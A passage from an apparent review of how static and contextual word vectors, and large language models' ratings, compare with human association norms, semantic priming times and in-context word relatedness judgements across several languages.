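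Rodriguez and Merlo then looked for asymmetry in BERT. Cosine is symmetric, but a contextual model can give two words different vectors when their order changes, so they compared sentences like *North Korea is similar to China* with the reverse. In 16 of 21 pairs, the cosine between the two names was higher when the more prominent country came second, which is the order people prefer. When they replaced *is similar to* with *is essentially* and *is roughly*, the counts were 12 and 14, which chance could easily produce.

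The pattern did not extend to ordinary words. For 652 pairs such as *dog* and *animal*, the cosine was slightly higher with the general word first (0.452 against 0.443), although the natural order is *a dog is essentially an animal*. BERT's neighbours also differed from human answers in frequency. In the Florida norms, 63% of the answers are more common than their cue, but only 30% of BERT's neighbours are.

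Rodriguez and Merlo also compared neighbourhood density in 18,571 pairs where people give the answer in response to the cue but not the reverse. They counted the neighbours of each word, meaning words with a cosine of at least 0.2 to it. They expected the answer to have more neighbours than the cue, but it did in only 27% of the pairs. The result is a problem for the conditional probability too. When vectors have equal length, this probability is higher from cue to answer than from answer to cue if the answer has the more crowded neighbourhood, so applying it to BERT's input vectors would probably give the wrong direction for most of these pairs.

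Associations also violate the triangle inequality, the rule that if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C. *Asteroid* leads to *belt* and *belt* to *buckle*, but *asteroid* and *buckle* are barely related. Of 12,664 such triples from the Florida norms, only 263 have a link between the first and last word. A contextual model can represent this because it gives *belt* one vector beside *asteroid* and another beside *buckle*. Rodriguez and Merlo found that BERT agreed with the norms on most violations when the threshold for counting two words as close was high.

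That agreement is weak evidence. About 98% of the triples are violations, so a model that labelled every triple a violation would nearly always be right, and raising the threshold makes any model label more triples as violations. Static vectors can pass the test too. If *belt* has a cosine of 0.8 with both other words, the cosine between *asteroid* and *buckle* can be as low as 2 × 0.8² − 1 = 0.28, far below the threshold.

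### Static vectors and priming times

Mandera and colleagues tested static vectors on the Semantic Priming Project, an English data set in which each of 1,661 target words follows two related and two unrelated primes. They standardised each participant's response times, averaged them for 5,734 prime-target pairs, and fitted a regression with the frequency, length and spelling neighbourhood of both words as predictors. They then added the cosine distance between prime and target and measured how much more variance the regression explained.

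| | Lexical decision | Naming |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency, length and spelling only | 38.9% | 31.2% |
| + latent semantic analysis (an older count model) | 43.9% | 32.7% |
| + best skip-gram | 44.6% | 33.2% |
| + best CBOW | 45.5% | 33.2% |
| + best count model | 45.7% | 33.2% |

The vectors add as much as 6.8 percentage points in lexical decision and 2 in naming. Part of this gain must come from the difference between related and unrelated primes, since the regression includes both. The gain therefore does not show how well the vectors predict which related pairs produce more priming than others.

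Training text mattered as much as the type of model. The best CBOW and count models for lexical decision were trained on 385 million words of film and television subtitles rather than a web collection of 2 billion words. Mandera and colleagues calculate that someone who read 300 words a minute for 16 hours a day would take in about 1.9 billion words in 18 years, so the web collection contains more than anyone would read in that time. It also contains rarer words. In a model trained on both collections, the neighbours of *elephant* include *howdah* (a seat on an elephant's back) and *mahout* (an elephant driver), whereas training on subtitles alone gives *giraffe*, *tusk*, *zoo* and *hippo*.

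The vectors predicted performance about as well as human association strengths did. On 2,904 pairs that appear in the Florida norms, the explained variance in lexical decision was 41.7% after adding the human association strengths and 41.9% after adding CBOW distances. In naming, the figures were 32.7% and 32.0%. All of these pairs are associated to some degree, which narrows the range of distances and makes every predictor look weaker.

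Mandera and colleagues also argue that word2vec is more plausible as a model of the mind than methods that first build a complete table of word counts. Word2vec learns from one example at a time, by correcting its predictions. With negative sampling, each step changes the centre word's vector w by

η (y − σ(c · w)) c

Here c is the vector of the other word, y is 1 for a real neighbour and 0 for a noise word, and η sets the size of the step. The term in brackets is the difference between the actual outcome and the model's prediction. The Rescorla–Wagner model, a classical theory of how animals learn to associate events, also changes its associations in proportion to this kind of error. The researchers do not claim that people learn words exactly like this, and they describe the link between these models and psychological principles as loose.

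### Priming in English and Polish

Priming differences for single words are noisy, which limits any test of this kind. For *Measuring the Semantic Priming Effect Across Many Languages* (2025), Buchanan, Cuccolo and colleagues therefore collected a much larger data set, SPAML, from 25,163 participants in 19 languages. Participants judged a continuous series of letter strings, so primes and targets looked alike. Related primes sped up responses by 0.12 standard deviations on average. The average split-half reliability of the priming effects for single words was 0.56. The researchers estimate that a reliability of 0.80 would require about 557 participants per word and condition.

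Rojewska used the English and Polish parts of these data to compare fastText vectors trained on subtitles with the small and large versions of OpenAI's *text-embedding-3*, which have 1,536 and 3,072 numbers per vector. The test is stricter than that of Mandera and colleagues. Rojewska predicted the priming effect of each target (the standardised time after the unrelated prime minus the time after the related one) from the corresponding difference between the two cosines. Rojewska also asked GPT-4o-mini to rate from 0 to 100 how strongly one word brings the other to mind and how many features the two share. The table gives the share of variance that each regression explains for the same 935 targets in both languages.

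| Predictors | English | Polish |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency and length only | 4.2% | 3.4% |
| + fastText | 11.4% | 4.7% |
| + OpenAI small | 7.1% | 3.6% |
| + OpenAI large | 8.6% | 3.8% |
| + all three sets of vectors | 12.5% | 4.8% |
| + GPT-4o-mini ratings | 4.8% | 3.6% |
| + fastText and ratings | 11.4% | 4.8% |

FastText is the best single predictor in both languages. Adding OpenAI's large model improves prediction slightly in English but not reliably in Polish. The split-half reliability is 0.72 for English and 0.52 for Polish, so even a perfect model could explain only about 72% and 52% of the variance. The best English regression explains about a sixth of that maximum, and the best Polish regression explains less than a tenth.

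FastText's lead doesn't show that static vectors beat contextual ones in general. The OpenAI models are text embedding models, and Rojewska gave them one or two words at a time, so the comparison leaves out vectors pooled over many sentences. The training texts also differ, and subtitles had already proved good for predicting priming. The SPAML researchers chose the related primes with the same fastText vectors, but this probably put fastText at a disadvantage, because it removed pairs with low cosines and so narrowed the range of cosines. Rojewska also summarises a 2023 study by Cassani and colleagues that used averaged BERT vectors. These vectors matched similarity ratings better than word2vec did (correlations above 0.5 against about 0.3), but word2vec fitted priming better.

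The ratings from GPT-4o-mini did not predict priming, although they were stable, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.99 between two runs. Rojewska suggests that explicit judgements do not capture the automatic process behind priming. That cannot be the whole explanation, because people's own associations are also explicit answers, and they predicted priming about as well as vectors did in the earlier English data. The use of a single prompt and a small model may be part of the reason.

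All the vectors predict priming less accurately in Polish than in English. The SPAML team translated the Polish words from English, which can weaken an association, and Polish words take many forms, which spreads the evidence about each word over several vectors. The priming effects of matching word pairs in the two languages correlate at only 0.23, or about 0.37 after correcting for noise in both data sets. This suggests that much of the variation in priming between pairs is specific to the language.

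### Does a good fit make a theory of meaning?

Mandera and colleagues conclude that distributional semantics "can successfully explain semantic priming data". Lake and Murphy (2020), in *Word meaning in minds and machines*, object to inferring a theory of word meaning from this success. They point out that both priming and association depend heavily on how often words and things occur together. A model trained on text learns these patterns, so it can predict the data without representing what the words mean. For example, someone could know that *cat* goes with *bowl* without knowing what a cat looks like or which animals to call cats.

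They also argue that if the same cosine predicts both similarity and association, it cannot be a measure of either one, because psychologists have good reasons to keep the two apart. A 2000 meta-analysis by Lucas found that similar words prime each other even when they are not associated, but only about half as strongly as associated words do.

For Lake and Murphy, a word's meaning is a link to a concept, which in turn connects to perception, action and the rest of a person's knowledge. A theory of meaning should therefore explain how people:

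- describe what they see
- choose words to express their goals
- respond to instructions
- understand new combinations such as *apartment dog*
- change their beliefs because of what they hear

A table of word2vec vectors does none of this by itself. Chat models now follow instructions and describe photographs, so the list separates people from AI systems less sharply than it did in 2020. Still, a good fit to priming times would not be evidence that a model has these abilities.

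The priming researchers can reasonably answer part of this criticism. Vectors learned from text offer an account of where the links between words come from, whereas predicting priming from association norms only explains one human behaviour by another. Vectors also exist for far more words and languages. Mandera and colleagues also make a narrower claim than the one Lake and Murphy attack, since explaining priming is not the same as explaining meaning.

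Still, the results support the objection. The subtitle vectors that predict lexical decision well place *tusk* and *zoo* next to *elephant*, though these words are associated with *elephant* rather than similar to it in meaning. In Lake and Murphy's own check, a CBOW model trained on 630 billion words gave *dog* neighbours that suit a theory of meaning better, such as *puppy*, *canine*, *beagle* and *cat*.

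A direct test of whether vectors predict priming beyond association strength would enter both in the same regression. Hutchison and colleagues did this in 2008 with 300 English pairs and latent semantic analysis, and found that association strength predicted priming but the vectors did not. Mandera and colleagues reply that the two predictors overlap, that the vectors may have been poor, and that differences between response times are unreliable. Their own comparison with the Florida norms entered the two predictors in separate regressions, so it does not answer this question. The SPAML data are more reliable and would allow a better test, especially with pairs such as *horse* and *deer* that are alike but seldom come to mind together.

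## Judging the same word in different sentences

The ratings, associations and response times described so far concern words without a sentence, which suits static vectors. People can also judge what *bank* means in a particular sentence, but a static vector is the same in every sentence and can't capture the difference. Contextual vectors correlate with these judgements at around 0.6. In the best-controlled English experiment, however, two contextual models together explained only about half as much of the variation as a dictionary's division into senses. Static vectors compare better with contextual ones when all the words come from one topic and the training text does too.

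### One vector for two senses

Suppose that the first number in a vector stands for money and the second for water, so that *loan* is (1, 0) and *shore* is (0, 1). A model with a separate vector for each sense of *bank* could use (1, 0) for the institution and (0, 1) for the riverside, but word2vec has one vector for both. Each time *bank* occurs in the training text, the program moves that vector a little towards the vectors of the neighbouring words. Sentences about money pull it one way and sentences about rivers the other. If 80% of the occurrences are about money, and every occurrence pulls equally hard, the vector settles at

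0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 1) = (0.8, 0.2)

| Vector for *bank* | Cosine with *loan* | Cosine with *shore* |
|---|---|---|
| Money sense only | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| River sense only | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Mixed, 50% money | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Mixed, 80% money | 0.97 | 0.24 |

The mixed vector lies between the vectors for the two senses, closer to the more common one. In *they fished from the bank*, *bank* means nearly the same as *shore*, but the cosine between their vectors is still 0.24. In real training, the vector is probably skewed slightly less towards the common sense, because word2vec makes smaller updates as its predictions improve, so each sentence using the common sense moves the vector less than a sentence using the rare one.

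If the task is to compare *bank* in two sentences, a static model uses the same vector for both, so the cosine is always 1. The model therefore predicts none of the variation in people's answers.

### Ambiguous words in matched sentences

For *RAW-C*, Trott and Bergen (2021) wrote four short sentences for each of 112 ambiguous English words, two for each of two meanings. The sentences for *bat* are *He saw a fruit bat*, *He saw a furry bat*, *He saw a wooden bat* and *He saw a baseball bat*. The sentences usually differ by only one word, so any change in people's judgements must come from that word. Each word's four sentences make six pairs, two with the same meaning and four with different meanings, which gives 672 pairs in total.

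Seventy-seven students rated how related the two uses were, from 0 ("totally unrelated") to 4 ("same meaning"), and no student rated the same word twice. Pairs with the same sense averaged 3.46, and pairs with different senses averaged 1.31. When the senses differed, the median rating was 0 for homonyms, whose meanings are unrelated (*bat*), and 2 for polysemous words, whose meanings are connected (*lamb* as animal and as meat).

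For each pair, Trott and Bergen computed the cosine distance between the model's two vectors for the ambiguous word. BERT's distances correlated with the ratings at −0.58 and ELMo's at −0.53. The correlations are negative because a larger distance should mean a lower rating. A typical student's ratings correlated at 0.79 with the average of the other students' ratings.

| Predictors of the average rating | Variance explained |
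|---|---|
| BERT and ELMo distances | 37% |
| Dictionary labels (same or different sense, homonym or polysemous) | 66% |
| Labels and distances together | 71% |

The last row shows that at least 71% of the variation is not noise. The two models together therefore explain only about half as much as a few simple predictors can, though the distances add some information that the labels lack.

The models' cosine distances make two uses of the same sense look less related than people judge them to be, and two senses of a homonym look more related. Trott and Bergen conclude that people use some kind of category, probably a fuzzy one, which shrinks differences within a sense and exaggerates differences between senses. The rating scale may have contributed, since people can choose the end point labelled "same meaning" for a pair like *fruit bat* and *furry bat*, whereas cosine distance varies continuously.

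The two models also barely distinguished homonyms from polysemous words. Nair and colleagues found in 2020 that BERT does distinguish them, but they used naturally occurring sentences. A five-word sentence with a single clue may give the model too little context, though it is enough for a person.

The models miss some information about perception and action. In *Contextualized Sensorimotor Norms* (2022), people rated the same words in the same sentences for how strongly they involve the senses and the body. Differences in these ratings helped predict relatedness judgements even when BERT's distances and the dictionary labels were also used as predictors.

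Rivière, Beatty-Martínez and Trott (2024), in *Evaluating Contextualized Representations of (Spanish) Ambiguous Words*, ran a similar experiment with 102 Spanish nouns and 812 sentence pairs. One set of sentences contrasts *aceite* (oil) for olives and cooking with *aceite* for engines and cars. The results were very close to the English ones. BETO, a Spanish BERT with 12 layers, had a correlation with human ratings of 0.61 in absolute value, compared with 0.77 for a typical rater. Its distances explained 36% of the variance in the ratings, while the label "same sense" or "different sense" explained 61% by itself.

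BETO's last layer did best, but layer 7 did almost as well (35%), and layer 6 separated same-sense from different-sense pairs most clearly. The models also fitted the participants' ratings better when Rivière and colleagues added full stops to the input, even though the participants had read the sentences without them.

### Two words in one passage

Context can affect a word's meaning even when its dictionary sense stays the same. For example, *butter* seems more like vegetable oil after *Arthur poured the butter into a dish*. Testing such gradual effects requires raters who read the context, and the raters for an earlier data set, Stanford's SCWS, may not have done so. Armendariz, Purver and colleagues (2019) point out in *CoSimLex* that a typical SCWS rater correlated at only 0.52 with the average of the others, while word2vec, which ignores the sentences, scored 0.65. The target words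 were in bold, so raters could easily skip the rest of the text.

For their own data set, Armendariz and colleagues took word pairs from SimLex-999 and found two Wikipedia passages for each pair, each three sentences long and containing both words. Raters first read a passage with the pair unmarked and wrote down two words that it inspired. They then saw the pair in bold and rated its similarity. *Water* and *ice* scored 2.57 out of 10 in one passage and 8.13 in the other.

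The final English set has 340 pairs. The average rating changed by 2.16 points between passages, and the change was statistically significant for 61% of the pairs. This effect is large, but the researchers chose passages likely to produce one. They used ELMo and BERT to find passages in which the two words' vectors were especially close or far apart, added some random passages, and had an expert choose the two passages with the greatest contrast. The set may therefore contain more of the changes that these models detect than ordinary text does.

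Armendariz, Purver and colleagues (2020), in *SemEval-2020 Task 3*, describe the competition that used these data. Its first task was to predict the change. If xᵢ is the model's change in similarity for pair i and yᵢ is the change in people's ratings, the score is

Σ xᵢyᵢ / √(Σ xᵢ² · Σ yᵢ²)

This is the cosine between the two lists of changes. A static model predicts a change of 0 for every pair unless the passages contain different forms of a word, such as *man* and *men*, so it can score only slightly above 0. The second task was to predict the ratings themselves, and it was scored by a combination of Pearson and Spearman correlation.

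| | English: change | English: ratings | Croatian: change | Croatian: ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Multilingual BERT, last layer | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Best competition entry | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Typical rater | – | 0.77 | – | 0.76 |

In Croatian, an ELMo model trained on that language beat multilingual BERT, but in Slovene the order was reversed. The Finnish set has only 24 pairs, too few to rank the models.

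A good score on one task did not imply a good score on the other. The entry that won the English ratings task (0.723) adjusted SimLex-999 ratings, which people had given without context, to fit the passage. It came last among the officially ranked English entries at predicting changes (0.544). A modified BERT won the English change task but came last on ratings (0.437). Most of the variation in the ratings is between word pairs, so a system can predict much of it from a pair's general similarity, which static vectors also contain. The entry that did best on Croatian combined static vectors with BERT's.

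One team compared layers and found that the middle to final layers did best in every language. BERT performed best in its last layer and XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, in the middle. Lower layers often did best in earlier tests of words without a sentence, where the influence of a particular context is mostly noise. When the judgement depends on the context, the model needs enough layers to incorporate that context into its representation of the word.

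### The same word as noun and verb

In *Word class flexibility*, Li, Thomas and colleagues (2020) measured how similar the noun and verb meanings are for the 138 English words that most often serve as both. Five people per word wrote one sentence with the noun and one with the verb, then rated the similarity of the two meanings from 0 to 2. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (Li, 2022) lists the average rating for each word. Forty words, including *answer* and *help*, average 2, and 13, including *ring* and *bear*, average 0.

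For each model, Li and colleagues averaged a word's vectors over all its noun uses in a sample of British English, did the same for its verb uses, and took the cosine between the two averages. Their static baseline, GloVe, can score above chance here because nouns and verbs occur in different forms, and forms such as *ring*, *rings* and *rang* have different vectors.

BERT and multilingual BERT correlated more strongly with the ratings than ELMo and XLM-R did, and BERT also outperformed GloVe. The transformers' correlations rose until about layer 4 and then stayed level. The paper plots the correlations without giving their values, so the ranking of the models is clearer than the size of the differences between them.

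XLM-R's weak result may occur because its vectors all point in nearly the same direction. In its last layer, the average cosine distance between a word's noun and verb vectors is about 0.004, compared with about 0.12 for BERT. A few dominant dimensions could easily hide the differences in meaning, and standardising the vectors would test this.

The ratings are also rough. Each is an average from five people, who judged whichever senses came to mind when they wrote their sentences, but the model's average covers every sense in the sample. *Head* scores 0, presumably because people thought of a body part and of heading somewhere, but *to head a company* is much closer in meaning to *the head of a company*.

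### The context that raters supply

Lists such as SimLex-999 contain no sentences, but raters see each word beside another. They probably take *bank* to mean a riverside when it is paired with *river* and a financial institution when it is paired with *loan*. A static model uses the same vector for *bank* in both pairs. In the calculation above, *bank* and *shore* have a cosine of 0.24, although a rater may well judge them close to synonyms.

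A 2023 study of verbs tested whether this helps to explain where word vectors fail. The researchers used ERNIE, a transformer similar to BERT, and compared its similarities with the SimVerb-3500 ratings after removing opposites. They first gave ERNIE each verb by itself, then added example sentences of increasing quality:

| Source of the context | Gain in correlation |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences containing the word | +0.05 |
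| Only sentences that use it as a verb | +0.08 |
| Example sentences from a dictionary | +0.12 |
| Dictionary sentences sorted by sense, most similar pair of senses | +0.13 |

In the last row, the similarity of two words a and b is the largest cosine between any sense of a and any sense of b. This fits the idea that raters compare words in their closest senses. In the example, it would give *bank* and *shore* a cosine of 1. The gain from sorted dictionary sentences was also about twice as large for the verb pairs with the most senses as for those with the fewest. But choosing the best pair of senses added only 0.01 to the result from unsorted dictionary sentences, so most of the benefit came from good examples of typical use rather than from matching senses.

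Opposites are harder because words like *happy* and *sad* have similar vectors, but people rate them as very dissimilar. ConceptNet vectors are static vectors built from text and a network of known word relations. On SimVerb-3500, removing opposites, about a tenth of the pairs, raised these vectors' correlation with human ratings from 0.57 to 0.68. On the verbs of SimLex-999, removing opposites raised it from 0.53 to 0.71.

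The researchers suggest that seeing *happy* beside *sad* draws attention to the one respect in which they differ. This has some independent support. Crutch and colleagues found in 2012 that people rate opposites almost as similar as synonyms when they rate individual features separately. Removing the opposites doesn't prove this explanation, because dropping the pairs on which a model does worst will raise its score whatever the cause. The instructions to raters also matter, since WordSim-353 raters had to treat opposites as similar. When the researchers entered both words into ERNIE together, so that each could serve as context for the other, the results for opposites did not improve. The failure on words with several senses is therefore better explained than the failure on opposites.

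Context can also affect how people rate words that do not appear in it. In one of the pilot experiments for CoSimLex, reading a related passage shifted the similarity ratings of many word pairs, including some that the passage did not contain.

### Static vectors trained on one topic

If people have a particular context in mind when they rate a list of animals, a researcher can try to give a static model the same context by choosing its training text. For *Context Matters* (2019), Iordan, Giallanza and colleagues trained one word2vec model on 70 million words of Wikipedia articles about nature and another on 50 million words about transport. They asked people to rate the similarity of ten animals, such as *bear* and *cat*, and ten vehicles, such as *bicycle* and *car*. Each set makes 45 pairs, and each participant rated only one set. The table gives Pearson correlations.

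| Vectors | Training words | Animals | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec, nature | 70 million | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| word2vec, transport | 50 million | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| word2vec, random Wikipedia sample | 60 million | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| word2vec, all of Wikipedia | 2 billion | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| GloVe, web pages | 42 billion | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| BERT | 3 billion | 0.42 | 0.67 |

On each set, the static model trained on the matching topic did best, though it was trained on a tiny fraction as much text as BERT. A model trained on a random sample of similar size did badly, so the topic helped. Articles about wildlife hardly ever use *bear* to refer to a falling stock market, so training on them avoids much of the mixing of the word's senses. It may also make the vectors depend more on the properties that matter when people compare animals, such as size.

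The direction of the result for animals is convincing, but the result depends on only ten words. For vehicles, the lead over BERT is only 0.045, while the standard error of a correlation of 0.7 over 45 pairs is about 0.08. Iordan and colleagues report much smaller margins of error and call the difference significant, but a different set of ten vehicles could easily reverse it.

Choosing suitable training text answers part of the objection to static vectors. Someone who knows that the words name animals can do this in advance, but the resulting model still has one vector for *bear*, so it represents the word identically in any two sentences about bears.

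Apallius de Vos, van den Boogerd and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing in context*, kept the word vectors u and v but replaced their cosine with the cosine of Bu and Bv, where B is a matrix fitted to people's ratings. B stretches the dimensions that matter in a category and shrinks the others. The ratings cover 2,418 pairs from eight categories, and each participant rated pairs from a single category. They entered the words into BERT and GPT-2 without a sentence. In the table, "plain" is the ordinary cosine and "fitted" is the cosine with B.

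| Category | BERT: plain / fitted | GPT-2: plain / fitted | word2vec: plain / fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.10 / 0.31 | −0.02 / 0.20 | 0.21 / 0.29 |
| Clothing | 0.14 / 0.55 | 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.42 / 0.53 |
| Professions | 0.19 / 0.50 | 0.54 / 0.65 | 0.57 / 0.64 |
| Sports | 0.18 / 0.45 | 0.32 / 0.56 | 0.42 / 0.53 |
| Vehicles | 0.22 / 0.50 | 0.39 / 0.65 | 0.72 / 0.74 |

With the plain cosine, word2vec leads in all five of these categories. Fitting B removes most of its lead, except for vehicles, so BERT and GPT-2 contain much of the relevant information but give it too little weight. The fitted scores are probably too high, because the words in the test pairs also occur in the training pairs, and Apallius de Vos and colleagues used the test pairs to decide when to stop training.

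They also gave BERT some context by placing typical adjectives before each word, as in *cotton coat* and *winter coat*. This lowered the plain cosine's score in all five categories, perhaps because an adjective that fits every garment equally well makes the garments' vectors more alike.

### When the clue comes after the word

In RAW-C, the clue to a noun's meaning comes before it (*marinated lamb*), but the clue to a verb's meaning comes after it (*broke the promise*). Autoregressive models like GPT-2 compute a word's vector only from that word and the ones before it, so they can give *broke* the same vector in all four of its sentences, just as word2vec does.

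For this reason, Rivière and Trott (2025) excluded the verbs in *Start Making Sense(s)*, which left 504 of the 672 pairs. They tested Pythia, a family of autoregressive models trained on the same text and ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. For each model, they used the layer whose cosine distances best explained the ratings.

The smallest model explained 15% of the variance, the 410-million-parameter model explained 52%, and the best model, with 6.9 billion parameters, explained 60%. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points on average, but the gains shrank as the models grew, and the 410-million model reached 92% of the largest model's score. The comparable figure for people is 64%, but it measures agreement between raters and is not a noise ceiling. Larger autoregressive models clearly fit human judgements better here, which was not true of the GPT-2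 models in the tests of isolated words. These scores are not comparable with the 37% for BERT and ELMo, because that figure includes the verbs.

Rivière and Trott also looked for the mechanism behind the models' fit with the human ratings. In the smallest model, one attention head in layer 3 placed an average weight of 0.76 on the word that settles the noun's meaning, such as *marinated* in *marinated lamb*. Its attention to that word grew at about the same time in training as the model's fit with the ratings. Switching off such heads made the fit worse, especially in the smallest model. When the researchers put *kind of* between the clue and the noun, or used a verb as the clue, the smallest model's heads were unreliable, but several heads in the 410-million-parameter model still attended to the right word.

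Leaving out verbs makes the test fair to Pythia but hides a limitation, because in ordinary text the clue to a word's meaning often comes after the word. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026), which covers GPT-2, Llama and Qwen, includes the sentences *The blue pen writes very smoothly* and *The large pen holds many pigs*, where only the words after *pen* show whether it means a writing tool or an enclosure.

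The RAW-C verbs would allow a direct comparison of masked models with left-to-right models such as Pythia. Pythia normally can't use the words that come after the verb, but it could if each sentence were written twice, as Liu and colleagues did for Llama 2. Testing a masked model on the same 168 verb pairs would then show how much of any remaining gap has another cause.

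## Reading a large language model's vectors and asking it for ratings

Researchers can read the internal vectors of chat models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, as they do with BERT and GPT-2. They can also ask chat models to rate or compare words, since these models are trained to follow instructions. GPT-4o's answers match average human ratings of pleasantness better than a regression from word2vec does, but chat models match human ratings less closely on how much a word involves the senses and the body. Vectors from large models do worse than word2vec with some methods and match human judgements well with others. These results contradict the idea that autoregressive models in general fit human judgements badly, although few of these studies include static vectors for comparison.

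### One word pair, two results

A large language model's rating of a word pair can differ from the similarity of its vectors for the two words. *Rethinking Word Similarity* (2025) notes that the people who rated word pairs for SimLex-999 gave *old* and *new* a low score, but opposites tend to have similar vectors. Suppose the cosine of *old* and *new* is 0.8. That number is the same whether the researcher wants to measure similarity or relatedness. A good model should give a low rating if asked how similar the meanings are and told that opposites count as different, and a high rating if asked how strongly the words are related.

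The model's rating also comes from a vector, but one at a different place in the text, the last token of the prompt. This vector can combine information about both words, the scale and the instructions. The model's output layer turns it into a probability for every possible next token, including the numbers on the scale. The researcher can record the most probable number or average the numbers, weighted by their probabilities. When Martínez and colleagues asked GPT-4o how concrete *shoot a film* is on a scale from 1 to 5, the answer 4 had a probability of 0.646, the answer 3 had 0.346, and the others had almost none. The weighted average is 3.66.

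Asking a model for ratings does not completely remove the problem with opposites. According to Conde, Grandury and colleagues' *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), Trott found in 2024 that GPT-4 systematically rates opposites as more similar than people do.

### Cosines from thirteen models

The simplest way to read a large model's vectors is to feed in one word at a time and compare the resulting vectors by cosine, as with word2vec. In *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) did this with seven large models and six older ones, including word2vec, GloVe and SBERT, a relative of BERT that produces vectors for whole sentences. Five of the large models are ordinary autoregressive models, such as Llama 2 and Mistral. The other two, OpenAI's ada-002 and Google's Gecko, are text embedding models.

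Mahajan and colleagues computed the cosine of every pair among about 80,000 words from WordNet. Random pairs had higher cosines in most of the large models, particularly OpenELM, ada-002 and Llama, than in the older models or Gecko. GPT-2 shows the same anisotropy, which does little harm if related pairs still have noticeably higher cosines than random ones. To check whether they do, the researchers used a collection of word pairs related by grammar or by meaning. Word2vec, GloVe, SBERT and Gecko separated related pairs from random ones most clearly, while OpenELM and ada-002 gave high cosines to both.

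They also tested the models on analogies. The table gives the share that each model solved.

| Model | Kind | Analogies solved |
|---|---|---|
| ada-002 | text embedding model | 41% |
| Gecko | text embedding model | 40% |
| GloVe | static | 35% |
| word2vec | static | 32% |
| SBERT | sentence model | 24% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | autoregressive | 14% |
| Llama 3, Mistral, OLMo | autoregressive | 5% each |
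| OpenELM (3 billion parameters) | autoregressive | 2% |

In the paper's table, only the two text embedding models cluster related words more tightly and do better on analogies, although the abstract attributes both results to large models generally. All five ordinary autoregressive models did worse than word2vec and GloVe, despite having billions of parameters. Ada-002 solved the most analogies although its cosines barely separated related pairs from random ones, so a model can rank words well even when its cosines lie in a narrow range.

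Mahajan and colleagues' method puts the autoregressive models at a disadvantage. They took the vectors from the last layer, gave the models each word without a sentence, and did not standardise the vectors. In earlier tests, each of these choices lowered scores. They also compared cosines with lists of related words rather than with human ratings, so the study does not directly measure how well any of the models fits people's judgements.

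Adding a few words to the input can change the result considerably. *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) put each word inside a short prompt before computing its vector with text embedding models. On SimLex-999, this raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.502 to 0.671 for OpenAI's *text-embedding-3-small* and from 0.568 to 0.650 for BGE-large. Pooled BERT vectors reached about 0.5 on this list. The gains are slightly overstated because the researchers report the best of several prompts for each model, and the best prompt differed between models and lists. With 999 pairs, choosing the best prompt could explain only a small part of the OpenAI model's 0.17 gain.

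### Projecting words onto axes

Cosine similarity compares whole vectors, but a researcher can also measure where a word lies along one direction, such as from *bad* to *good*. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) did this in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* for 360 words and 32 scales, including beautiful–ugly and soft–hard. They collected ratings from 1,750 Americans, with about 24 people rating each word on each scale. They took vectors from two autoregressive Llama models, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 70 billion.

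For each word, they put four prompts into the model, such as "Tell me about" followed by the word, and averaged the vectors of all the tokens. They used a layer about a third of the way through the small model and one halfway through the large model. To build an axis, they collected ten pairs of opposites for each scale, such as *good* and *bad* or *great* and *terrible*, and averaged the differences:

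axis = (1/10) Σ (vector of positive word − vector of negative word)

A word's position on the scale is the projection of its vector onto this axis, which equals the dot product w · axis up to a constant factor.

In an invented example with one pair of opposites, *good* is (5, 12) and *bad* is (1, 12), so the axis is *good* minus *bad*, or (4, 0). If *holiday* is (6, 11) and *army* is (2, 13), their dot products with the axis are 24 and 8, which puts *holiday* much nearer the good end. The cosine between *holiday* and *army* is still 0.94, because their large second numbers dominate it. Projection avoids much of the trouble with anisotropy. If all vectors share a constant part c, it cancels out of the axis and adds the same amount, c · axis, to every word's position, which leaves correlations unchanged.

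Kozlowski and Boutyline found positive correlations between positions and human ratings on all 32 scales, from just above 0.3 to more than 0.8. The small model did slightly better than the large one, and two Qwen models gave similar results. Unlike the regressions from word vectors to ratings, this method fits no weights to the ratings, so it cannot overfit them.

The cosines between the model's axes also predicted the correlations between people's ratings on different scales. For instance, people who find a word beautiful also tend to find it soft. In both the survey and the models, a few dimensions account for much of the variation. The first three principal components explain more than 45% of the variance of the 32 axes in the small model and more than 33% in the large one, whereas any three dimensions would explain about 9% if the axes were all at right angles.

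The main results include no static vectors, so they do not show whether Llama does better than word2vec would. A good result from word2vec would not be surprising, since Hollis and Westbury found that one of its principal components correlates with concreteness and another with pleasantness. The study does establish that the middle layers of an autoregressive model contain information about many properties that people rate, and that a few example words are enough to find it.

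### Do a model's answers reflect its vectors?

Psychologists cannot see a person's representation of a word, so they infer it from behaviour. With a language model, they can check the inference against the model's vectors. Schiekiera and colleagues did this with 5,000 common English nouns and eight instruction-following models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen.

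In the forced-choice task, the model saw a cue and 16 other nouns and had to choose the two most related to the cue. Each cue had 313 trials, so that each of the other nouns appeared once. In the free-association task, the model gave five associations to the cue, and repeated this 126 times. Two nouns count as similar in a model's behaviour if it chose or produced similar words for both. Schiekiera and colleagues then used RSA to compare these similarities with the cosines between the same model's vectors. The table gives the correlations, averaged over models, layers and four ways of extracting the vectors.

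| Compared with a model's own vectors | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Vectors of the other seven models, averaged | 0.74 |
| The model's forced choices | 0.43 |
| fastText | 0.20 |
| The model's free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

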